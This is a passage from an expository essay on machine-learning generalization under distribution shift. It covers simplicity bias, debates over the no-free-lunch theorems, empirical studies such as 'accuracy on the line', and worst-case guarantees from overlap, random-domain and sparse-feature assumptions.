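So far the intended rule has been shorter than the shortcut, but often it is longer. For example, checking for blue at the bottom of a photo is easier than telling a water bird from a land bird by its bill and feet. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) also treat learning as compression and work out when it leads to the shortcut.

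In their account, an ideal learner picks the rule with the smallest total cost,

L + N × d,

where L is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of training examples, and d is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. The length counts once and the waste counts for every example, so short rules win on small data sets and accurate rules win on large ones. The learner gives up the shortcut for the intended rule when N exceeds

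(L_intended − L_shortcut) / (d_shortcut − d_intended).

Suppose the rule about the bird is 10,000 bits longer than the rule about the background but saves 0.1 bits per photo, because some water birds in the training set are standing on land. A learner that prefers short rules will then switch to the bird rule at 100,000 photos. If such exceptions are rarer and the saving is only 0.01 bits per photo, it will switch at a million. If there are no exceptions, the bird rule saves nothing and the learner never switches. The photos are then equally consistent with a world where the bird determines the answer and one where the background does, and a learner that prefers short rules will choose the wrong one however many photos it sees.

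More data can also make things worse. A complicated cue may predict the training labels slightly better than the intended rule. For example, marks left by a particular camera may show where a photo was taken, and so which birds are likely to be in it. If the learner prefers simple rules, the gain in accuracy on a small data set is too small to outweigh the cue's extra complexity. With enough data the gain becomes large enough, and the learner switches from a rule that would have worked after the shift to one that won't. For this kind of problem, there is a range of training-set sizes in which a preference for simplicity protects against the shift.

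Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to say whether a handwritten digit is below or above five. Each image also carried two unreliable cues: the digit's colour, which is easy to use, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which a network can exploit only by memorizing the patterns. The researchers estimated the complexity of each rule by training networks on one cue at a time, and from this predicted the training-set size at which an ordinary network would change its main cue. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit's shape rose and then fell again as the data grew. The networks changed over gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump, and the cues were designed to be cleanly separable, which is seldom true of photographs. Still, this is good evidence that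 simplicity can favour either rule, depending on how complex each one is, which can sometimes be measured in advance.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports evidence on the other side. In experiments that varied the strength of the preference for simplicity in CLIP, a family of image models trained on captioned pictures, a stronger preference improved accuracy both on familiar data and under shift. On wildlife photos from automatic cameras, the relative gains in average accuracy for three networks were between 4.8 and 9.9 percent.

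The two results are compatible if broad earlier training changes which rules are simple for a network. Marty and colleagues suggest that it does, because a model that has already learned a lot of structure needs fewer extra bits to express the intended rule. "The animal in the picture" may be a shorter rule for a network that can already recognize animals than for one that starts from nothing. Pretraining in effect changes the language in which a rule's length is measured. That would be encouraging for large models, but the argument would then depend on what a particular model has learned rather than on a general fact about the universe.

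### Can the preference be justified?

The evidence for structure comes from data already collected, so concluding that future conditions will have the same structure is an inductive step. David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that one cannot justify induction by pointing to its past success. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed answering the no-free-lunch theorems by assuming that a rule which fits enough training examples will also fit unobserved ones. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this assumption faces Hume's objection. They reply, largely on practical grounds, that everyone relies on a bias of this sort, including scientists, and that it generally works.

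Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a more careful defence, which splits Hume's argument into two parts. The first is that logic alone cannot show that induction will succeed, and the second is that experience cannot show it without circularity. The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of only the first part. Reaching a sceptical conclusion also requires supposing that all learning rests on a single assumption that nature is orderly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers, including Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who argue instead that each inference needs some assumption but different inferences need different ones. Someone who expects a bird classifier to work in a new region can point out that ducks have webbed feet there too, without having to defend the uniformity of nature.

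On this view, a learning method takes two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules the user has chosen for the problem. The method should do about as well as the best rule in the set, and standard training provably does. With a million candidate rules and 10,000 examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule by at most √(ln 1,000,000 / 20,000), or 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst rule's. This is a good reason to prefer standard training, so Wolpert's claim that standard methods have no more justification than their opposites is misleading.

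Sterkenburg and Grünwald state two limits of this defence. The first is that the choice of model still has to be justified, perhaps by earlier inductions that need support in turn. Choosing a simple model does not avoid this. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) holds that any set of rules, simple or not, is a poor choice in some situations, and therefore that learning methods can be justified relative to a model but not absolutely. The second limit is that the guarantee requires independent examples from a single source, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald say can be relaxed only a little. Distribution shift violates this requirement, so a defence that works well for ordinary learning does not carry over unless the user also makes assumptions about what stays fixed when conditions change.

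Wolpert has replied directly to the appeal to simplicity, including a 2013 paper by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that sets Occam's razor against the no-free-lunch theorems. He says that such work assumes a prior that favours short descriptions and then shows that some algorithms do better under that prior. That is true, but it is consistent with his theorems. He had also argued in his 1996 paper that anyone who uses a learning algorithm bears the burden of proving that it does well on the real distribution of problems.

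Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since Wolpert gives no good reason for weighting all possible learning problems equally, and it is not even clear what a probability distribution over them would describe. Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different claims. Someone who says that all algorithms are equally good must justify the equal weighting. But a company that promises its diagnostic program will work in a new country must justify that promise, and it can't do so by pointing out that equal weighting is absurd.

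### The further premise

Wolpert's mathematics also helps to locate what the vacuity argument leaves out. To find an algorithm's expected performance, one multiplies its performance on each possible problem by the probability of that problem and adds up the results. For the red-pixel classifier there are two problems to consider, world A, where the plain rule is correct, and world B, where the reversing rule is. A learner that picks the plain rule has an expected accuracy on yellow-pixel photos of

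P(A) × 1 + P(B) × 0 = P(A).

The claim that the world is structured removes all the random worlds from the sum. A and B are both structured, so the claim doesn't determine how the remaining probability divides between them, and P(A) could still be 0.01.

The argument must therefore also assume that when rules fit the training data equally well but disagree about deployment cases, the learner usually prefers the correct rule. This must hold often enough for the intended use, and it must hold for the actual trained system rather than for an ideal learner with a convenient programming language.

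The premise is very plausible for cats and dogs, because a reversal would need a cause and nobody can think of one. It is doubtful for the water birds, because the shortcut is simple and accurate in training. Compressing more training data cannot distinguish such cases, since the competing rules compress it equally well. Evidence has to come from outside the training distribution, either from knowledge of what produces the correct answers or from cases in which conditions did change.

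## Checking how models have done under real shifts

Researchers have tested many thousands of models under distribution shift. They usually train each model on one distribution, then test it on new cases from that distribution and on cases from a different one. The results test the further premise of the vacuity argument, that a learner usually prefers a rule that is still correct after the shift, but only for the shifts that someone chose to measure. They don't affect whether the impossibility theorems are true.

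### Remade test sets and a straight line

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test for image classifiers. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could to avoid any shift, but accuracy still fell substantially. The models ranked in almost the same order as before, and on a graph of new accuracy against old accuracy, the points lay very close to a straight line.

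Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that a straight line accounts for (1 is a perfect fit). R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the remade test set, and 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The fit was looser for wildlife photos from cameras in new places, where R² was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

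This is evidence that shifts are usually benign. If models often improved in training by relying on shortcuts that later fail, higher training scores would often come with lower scores after the shift, and the line would slope down.

Models can lose a lot of accuracy under a shift even when the line slopes upward. Miller and his co-authors plot accuracies on the probit scale, which maps 50 percent to 0, 84 percent to about 1 and 97.7 percent to about 2. Suppose a shift lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale. A model with 80 percent accuracy drops to 63 percent, and a model with 95 percent drops to 87 percent. The second model is still more accurate, but its error rate has more than doubled.

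Locating the line also requires labelled cases from the new conditions. Several methods try to avoid this by estimating a model's accuracy from its behaviour on unlabelled cases. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that most rank models well under synthetic corruptions, such as added blur, but generally fail under natural shifts. A hospital with no labelled scans of its own can therefore use the line to choose between two programs, if it trusts that the line holds there, but it can't tell from the line how often the chosen program will be wrong.

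### A theory that predicts too much trouble

If worst-case theory described real shifts well, it should help to predict which models cope with them. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested this on a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues had published in 2007. With P for the training distribution, Q for the deployment distribution and f for the model, the bound is

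err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + d + λ.

Here d measures how easily a classifier can tell training inputs from deployment inputs, and λ is the lowest total error that any single rule in the available set achieves across the two distributions. To be useful, the bound needs the assumption that λ is small, meaning that some rule in the set works well on both.

The researchers trained about 12,000 networks by standard training on three collections: handwritten digits at various rotations, objects in several artistic styles, and objects from several photo collections. The assumption mostly held. But many networks did well on a new domain even though their internal features made it easy to tell that domain from the training domains. In those cases d was large, so the bound allowed far more error than occurred. For example, a classifier can easily separate sketches from photographs, which makes d large, but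 a network that has learned the shape of a dog may recognize one in either.

The bound is still correct, since it only limits how bad the error can be. But it predicts the actual error poorly, which supports people who find worst-case theory unhelpful in practice. Vedantam and colleagues found better predictors, including how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers, but no theory explains why these should work. Networks with the same accuracy on the training domains also differed considerably on new ones, and after training on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees, performance could be quite different at 15 degrees and at 0.

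### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to the line. The clearest involves slides of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, in which models had to detect whether a small patch contained a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, or chance, to about 95 percent. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Earlier training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between accuracy at the original hospitals and at the new one. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

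This is a real-world example of the red-pixel problem. Only some of these equally accurate models had learned rules that worked at the new hospital, so few of them would have an accuracy there close to the average for all the models.

The line can also slope the other way. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, are enough to produce this. A model flexible enough to fit every wrong label has to use irrelevant details to do so, such as the texture of one background. These details may do little harm on cases like the training data and much more when backgrounds change. The paper proves a lower bound on the error after a shift for a simple linear model, and finds the same pattern in real data sets. Larger data sets did not fix the problem and could make it worse.

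Models with higher training-distribution accuracy can also do better on the shifted test cases overall but worse on a group of them. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per data set, then used a program to search the shifted test cases for such a group. The table lists the largest group they found in each data set with a correlation below −0.3 between training-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the group.

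| Data set and shift | Shifted test cases | Largest group with a downward slope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, first new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Tumour slides, second new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects, new photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
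| Wildlife, new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 over all the patients and −0.60 over the group of 55,000. A trend can be positive overall even when it is negative for three-quarters of the cases. Suppose a weaker model is 75 percent accurate on 77 percent of patients and 50 percent accurate on the rest, while a stronger model is 73 percent accurate on the first group and 70 percent accurate on the second. The stronger model's average accuracy is then about 72 percent, compared with 69 percent for the weaker one, although it is slightly less accurate for most patients.

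A program that searches for downward slopes will tend to find some by luck, so the researchers chose the cases using one set of models and measured the slope on another. For the X-rays, the slope stayed downward even when the two sets contained different types of network. Random groups of cases kept the upward slope, and the cases that models most often got wrong showed almost no slope. The method therefore does more than collect hard or mislabelled examples. In the wildlife data, the program tended to select bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and to leave out those in the middle of daylight photos.

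The result is still weaker than the share of 77 percent suggests. A correlation measures the direction of a trend and how closely the points follow it, but not its steepness, so a correlation of −0.60 could go with a trivial loss of accuracy. The selected group is also not necessarily one that a clinic would serve. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was only slightly more common in the group (68 percent) than among all the patients (61 percent). In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their main claim from saying that the upward line "is often" a product of averaging to saying that it "can be". The evidence supports the softer version well. Anyone who knows which groups matter in a given use, such as patients with a certain disease, should ask for separate scores on them.

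### Which shifts get measured

The same lead researcher makes a more general objection to the record in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), which argues that most popular tests of robustness leave out the shifts that would do harm. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example much like the water birds, in which the training photos show most cows on grass and most camels on sand. If the test photos also show most cows on grass, a classifier that looks only at the grass will pass, so a useful test has to include cows on sand.

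Salaudeen and his co-authors derive conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal whether a model depends on such shortcuts. Under those conditions, a strong upward line should not appear. Most of the leading benchmarks have one, so by this standard they are unsuitable for testing whether models depend on shortcuts. This could also explain why specialized methods have rarely beaten standard training on these benchmarks, because a method that removes a shortcut gains nothing on a test where the shortcut still works.

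This is a convincing point about test design. To show whether a classifier relies on grass, a benchmark has to break the link between cows and grass. But it does not follow that harmful shifts are common in deployment. If researchers accept only benchmarks without an upward line, an upward line can never count as evidence that harm is rare. The popular benchmarks may have one because cows usually stand on grass in deployment, as they do in training.

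Measuring how common harmful shifts are would require a representative sample of the shifts that deployed systems encounter. Existing benchmarks don't provide one, because their builders needed labeled data that already existed, from recorded places or periods. This makes it easy to study a change of hospital but nearly impossible to study an unrecorded change in doctors' habits. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews how these benchmarks developed. It reports that even methods that did well on synthetic tasks had substantial performance losses on WILDS, a set of ten real-world data sets, and that NICO++, a later benchmark of 200,000 images, showed that its predecessors covered only a narrow range of shifts.

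So a long list of benign results supports predictions about the kinds of shift on the list. Applying those predictions to a new system also requires judging that the shift it will face is one of those kinds.

### Whether pretraining made the new cases familiar

The most impressive successes have come from pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large and varied dataset before it takes on a particular task. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions on the web. It can classify a picture without training on the task by comparing the picture with a written description of each possible answer. Models trained on ImageNet lost much of their accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet that researchers built to test robustness, while CLIP lost far less. A CLIP model could match an ImageNet-trained model on ordinary ImageNet photos and still score much higher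 on the altered ones.

This example seems to support the vacuity argument very strongly, but the model may have been trained on similar data. Whether a test involves a shift depends on what the model was trained on. A drawing of a dog is new to a network trained only on photographs, but it may be routine for one trained on a good part of the web.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested one form of this explanation. They removed from CLIP-style training data the images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do, then trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better under shift than ImageNet-trained models with matching scores on ordinary photos. Close copies of the test images therefore cannot be the main reason for CLIP's success.

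A broader form of the explanation could still be true. Even without the drawings that closely resemble test drawings, a web-sized collection can contain many others. A model could learn from these how drawings differ from photographs, which would again make the test drawings ordinary cases. More recent work on models built from CLIP has found signs that the test domains were present in its pretraining data, and also that resemblance between images does not by itself explain accuracy. The breadth of the training data and something else both seem to matter, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

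The same uncertainty affects tests of vision-language models. Salaudeen, Zhang and their co-authors tried these models, without further training, on the groups of cases where ordinary classifiers showed a downward slope. The slope was upward in every data set, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers decline to count this as robustness because the models may have been trained on these public data sets and, if not, the cases on both sides of the comparison were equally new to the models.

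One remedy is to control what a model has been trained on. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes testing models that start from scratch, or from pretraining without human labels, and using several test domains. This gives a cleaner measure of how well a method handles unfamiliar data, but it is less informative about the systems people use, nearly all of which depend on broad pretraining.

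Users benefit when a model works well on cases that pretraining has made familiar, whatever the reason for its success, but the reason matters for predicting how it will do on other cases. If CLIP handles drawings because the web is full of drawings, its success is weak evidence about how it would handle images from a new kind of medical scanner that nobody has yet put online.

### Recent tests of pretrained models

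In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies change one thing at a time, whereas real conditions often change in several ways at once. They trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and deployment distributions.

Their simplest data set consists of drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts in several colours, and the task is to name the shape. To create a shift in one version, they include only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts in the training set, so a model can fit it equally well by using shape or colour. The test set mixes all shapes with all colours. To add a second shift, they also restrict the background colours in training.

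Combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little further difference. Methods that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against others too, even if they were designed for only one. Simple data augmentation did best overall. Large pretrained models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, did well on the simple data sets but much worse on complex real-world ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models might well do better, but the contrast is a reason not to judge robustness from toy problems.

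Two studies from 2026 evaluate specialized pretrained models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patch with a tumour, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve models pretrained on microscope images of tissue. To create unfamiliar test cases without data from a new hospital, they grouped the images by similarity, held out whole groups, and trained a simple classifier on top of each model with the remaining groups. Compared with an ordinary random split, the average loss in AUC ranged from 0.02 on one data set to 0.23 on another. The best models lost about 0.07, while some older or smaller ones lost as much as 0.36.

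The data set with the loss of 0.23 has a known flaw: a random split can put images from the same patients and slides in both the training and test sets. Part of the loss therefore reflects an inflated score on the ordinary test. A model's number of parameters correlated only weakly with its AUC on the unfamiliar groups (0.22), and the gains from larger models levelled off at around 600 million parameters.

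The same study includes a small worst-case test. For each type of distortion, a program searched within set limits for the version that most lowered the model's performance. Under rotation, cropping and blur, average AUC stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0. Under pixel-level changes such as noise and image compression, it fell to between 0.4 and 0.6, close to guessing. Bad cases therefore exist near ordinary slides, and a program can find them. But the program chose distortions for the harm they did, so the figures do not measure how often a laboratory's own equipment would produce anything as harmful.

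Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models pretrained for tabular data. These models take labelled rows as examples and predict the labels of other rows without retraining. The tasks were to predict whether people in the American South vote, using examples from the rest of the country; whether children have raised levels of lead in their blood, with examples and test cases split by household poverty; and whether borrowers repay a line of credit, when repayment rates differ between the two groups.

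The reported losses in AUC ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for lead. A loss of 0.060 means that the model puts about six more of every 100 pairs of one affected and one unaffected child in the wrong order. These losses are mild, similar to that of the better of the two models in the California-to-Texas experiment. Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse under every shift, but their breakdown includes a few that improved slightly. Models that scored higher before the shift tended to score higher after it, as on Miller's line. Pretraining on real tables instead of synthetic ones raised scores before and after the shift but did not narrow the gap between them.

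AUC may also make the credit result look better than it is, because it depends only on how a model ranks cases. If far more borrowers default in the new group and the model underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion, its AUC does not change, but a bank that sets interest rates by the predicted risk will lose money.

### Right on average and right every time

Averages can hide failures within a single task as well as within a population. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested current language models for this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variants. The variants are very small shifts that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the skill and the difficulty the same.

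The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model is right on a single try, on all of four tries at one question, and on all sixteen tries at a family of four questions, with four tries per question.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Sixteen tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
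| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and averaged 85.8 percent on the sixteen-try measure. Some decline is expected because a model must answer correctly sixteen times instead of once. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2 percent chance of error on every try, it would get all sixteen right only 0.978^16 = 70 percent of the time. It scored 92.4 percent because its errors were concentrated: it was wrong nearly every time on about 2 percent of the questions, or roughly eleven, and right every time on almost all the others. Asking it again would therefore rarely correct a mistake. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest came from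 questions it sometimes got wrong.

A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so success on three versions of a task is weak evidence about the fourth. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three questions in only 11 of 324. Reviewers had checked that all four questions were clear and required the same reasoning. The models that failed the hard variant came from three competing companies, and nobody would have predicted their failures from the other three questions.

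Some of the errors fit the pattern of an indistinguishable pair. An AI judge estimated that in 8 percent of wrong answers, the model either gave the usual solution to a familiar puzzle whose key detail had changed or accepted a false premise. "Give the well-known answer" and "work out the answer from the text" lead to the same answer on every ordinary copy of a riddle, and training data contains mostly ordinary copies. Misread images were a far more common cause of error, at 73 percent.

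These failure rates do not carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. This selection favours questions that models get wrong, whereas the selection behind older benchmarks may have favoured questions they get right. Individual volunteers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Each volunteer saw a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the sixteen-try results.

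## Stating an assumption strong enough for a guarantee

Unlike a good record on past shifts, a worst-case guarantee limits the error under conditions nobody has tested. Proving one requires assuming enough about deployment to exclude the bad cases. For an indistinguishable pair of worlds, that means ruling out at least one of them. Researchers have proved guarantees from several such assumptions, which differ in how restrictive they are and how far anyone can check them.

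### Overlap

One natural assumption is that deployment brings familiar cases in new proportions. The shift is then a covariate shift, and nothing common in deployment was very rare in training. Aaronson and colleagues put a number on this with the weight ratio, which they take from a 2012 paper by Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner. With P for the training distribution and Q for the deployment distribution,

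r = the smallest value of P(E) / Q(E) among all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

An event is any set of inputs, such as scans of patients over 80. If these make up 20 percent of deployment scans and 2 percent of training scans, the weight ratio is at most 0.1. It cannot exceed 1, because the set of all inputs has probability 1 under both distributions.

The guarantee comes from looking at one particular event, the inputs on which the model h is wrong. If they make up a share of at least ε in deployment, they make up at least r times that share in training. Therefore

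err_Q(h) ≤ max(ε, err_P(h) / r).

A low ratio can turn a small error into a large one, or raise the number of training examples needed to keep the error small. For a set of rules with VC dimension V that includes the correct rule, the number of examples that ensures a deployment error of at most ε, except with probability δ, is

C × V/(rε) × ln(1/(δrε)),

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The table takes V = 10 and a ratio that holds for all events with a deployment probability of 1 percent or more.

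| Weight ratio | Limit on deployment error if error on the training distribution is 1% | Examples for a deployment error of 5%, with δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,200 × C |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2,700 × C |
| 0.1 | 10% | 17,000 × C |
| 0.01 | No useful limit | 212,000 × C |
| 0 | No limit | No number is enough |

The cut-off at ε makes the assumption much milder. Suppose a blood measurement follows a bell curve in both populations, with the same spread but a mean one standard deviation higher in deployment. If we count only events with a deployment probability of at least 5 percent, the weight ratio is about 0.08. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 percent reduces it to about 0.02. With no cut-off it is 0, because the higher the measurement, the rarer it is in training relative to deployment.

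Overlap also becomes harder to satisfy as inputs include more features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* for studies that compare treated with untreated people, where the mathematics is the same. Suppose no event is more than nine times as common in one group as in the other, and each person has p independent features with a standard deviation of 1. Their theorem then implies that the two groups' means differ by at most 2.67/√p per feature on average. That is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. The limit is looser when features are strongly correlated, but many small, independent differences are enough to violate overlap.

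The more a hospital records about each patient, the more plausible it is that two patients with identical records should get the same diagnosis, because fewer differences between them go unrecorded. But with more detailed records, fewer patients at a new hospital have a match in the training data.

Developers can partly check overlap without labels by training a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. If it flags 99 percent of the deployment inputs and 1 percent of the training inputs, the flagged inputs form an event E with P(E)/Q(E) = 0.01/0.99, so the weight ratio is at most about 0.01. If the classifier cannot separate the two groups, that is weaker evidence about overlap, because a better classifier might separate them.

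No such test exists for the other half of the assumption, that the correct answers stay the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses overlap and covariate shift, among other assumptions, to estimate a model's deployment error without labels from the new setting, but notes that nobody can test covariate shift directly from the observed data. Support for covariate shift has to come from knowing how the answers arise, which *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) links to cause and effect. The assumption suits cases where the input causes the answer, as a person's job and hours largely determine their income.

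Diseases, however, cause their symptoms, so in diagnosis it is more natural to assume label shift, in which each disease keeps its symptoms while its frequency changes. The right diagnosis for the same symptoms can then change. If a cough is nine times as common among people with flu as among others, a coughing patient has an 8 percent chance of having flu when 1 percent of people have it, and a 69 percent chance when 20 percent do. Someone who assumed covariate shift would still estimate 8 percent after an epidemic had raised the true chance to 69 percent.

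Overlap fails completely when deployment contains something new, like the yellow pixel, because the weight ratio is then 0. Aaronson and colleagues think this may happen in most cases people care about in practice.

### Domains drawn at random from one population

A developer with data from many hospitals can instead assume, as the lower bounds for domains do, that training and future hospitals are random draws from one population. Both the patients and the correct answers may then vary from hospital to hospital in any way. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, limit the error on most domains using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a model's error across the population. With probability at least 1 − κ, a randomly drawn domain satisfies

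error ≤ μ + σ × √((1 − κ)/κ).

This is Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability. If the mean error is 5 percent and the standard deviation is 3 percent, then for κ = 0.05 the limit is 5 + 3 × √19, or about 18 percent, so at least 95 percent of hospitals have an error no higher than that. To cover 99 percent of hospitals, the limit rises to about 35 percent.

If the errors followed a bell curve, 95 percent of hospitals would be below 9.9 percent. The general limit is higher because it also has to hold for lopsided populations, such as one in which 5 percent of hospitals have an error of 18.1 percent and the rest have 4.3 percent. That population also has a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percent, so nobody can lower the limit without knowing more about how the errors are distributed.

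A developer sees only a sample of hospitals, though, and has to estimate both numbers. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the mean that holds for every model in the learner's set at once. With n training domains, one of the terms that it adds to the training error is

3 × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

At 95 percent confidence, this term alone is 89 percentage points for 25 domains, 14 points for 1,000 and 4.4 points for 10,000. Testing one finished model on domains that played no part in its training requires fewer domains for a similar margin. A standard inequality gives a margin of 24 points for 25 domains and 3.9 points for 1,000.

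The standard deviation is harder to estimate, because it can depend on a few hospitals where the program does very badly. If 5 percent of hospitals are like this, a random sample of 25 has a 28 percent chance of containing none of them. Li and colleagues give a version of the limit that needs only the mean, because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed its mean. But for a mean of 5 percent and κ = 0.05, this limit is above 100 percent, since the program could be wrong about every patient in 5 percent of hospitals and perfect elsewhere.

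Dwork and colleagues avoid averages by adding an assumption, that some single rule does acceptably on every domain in the population, for example with an error below 30 percent. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. The rule that does best on its worst training domain then misses the target on a share of domains that is at most of the order of

(d × ln² n + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where d is the domain shattering dimension. For d = 10 and a tolerated share of 1 percent, the estimate of 1,000 training domains ignored the logarithms. With them, the formula asks for about 140,000 domains, again times an unknown constant. Their lower bound, which applies to a slightly larger family of domains, gives a figure of the order of 1,000, so the true requirement could be far below 140,000. If all the domains resemble one another closely enough, d is 1 and the formula asks for about 8,500.

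The assumption that the training hospitals were drawn at random is most secure when someone actually drew them that way. More often, they are the hospitals that were able and willing to share data, and the program is then used at the others. Nobody can sample next year's hospitals, either. The guarantee also assumes that a single rule can work well across hospitals, which fails if the same finding means opposite things in two places. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee allows poor performance in some domains without identifying them, so a patient cannot tell from it whether the local hospital is one of them.

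In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) ask what would ensure that a rule is the best possible on every domain, rather than acceptable on most. One sufficient condition is that the training domains together cover every combination of the factors that cause the answer and the factors that merely accompany it. For the bird classifier, this would mean photos of every kind of bird on every kind of background. They conclude that nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with a limited number of training domains. Methods that aim for these conditions can also discard information that the right rule needs, and Vuong and colleagues give this as one reason the methods do not consistently beat standard training.

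### A few relevant features

Overlap on the entire input is a lot to ask, because most of the input is usually irrelevant. Aaronson and colleagues therefore require it only for the features that matter. They assume that the correct rule f depends on at most k of the n input features, and that the learner picks a rule h that also uses at most k features and fits all the training examples. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, so that A has at most 2k members. If the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and deployment, then h has a deployment error of at most ε, except with probability δ, once the number of training examples reaches

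C × (V + k ln n)/ε × ln(1/(δε)).

Here V is the VC dimension of the rules available for any fixed choice of k features. The other features may change in any way.

The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree about an input depends only on the features in A. Since these have the same joint distribution in both settings, the two rules disagree equally often in both:

Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] = Pr_P[h(x) ≠ f(x)].

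The right-hand side is the ordinary error on the training distribution, which the classical theorems already bound. The only addition is the term k ln n, for selecting which features to use.

With V = 10, five relevant features out of 1,000, and both ε and δ at 5 percent, the formula gives about 5,300 examples times the unknown constant. With a million features instead of 1,000, it gives about 9,500, so having roughly a thousand times as many irrelevant features less than doubles the number of examples needed. The features in A do not need to have exactly the same distribution. If their weight ratio is at least r, replacing ε with rε in the formula is enough, and a ratio of 0.1 raises the 5,300 to about 74,000.

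The condition has to include the features that h uses, as the red-pixel example shows. The theorem gives no guarantee for a network that has learned the reversing rule, because that network uses the pixel and the pixel's colour changes. The guarantee still holds for a network that ignores the pixel, however the pixel changes. A preference for rules that use few features helps because the reversing rule needs one more feature than the plain rule.

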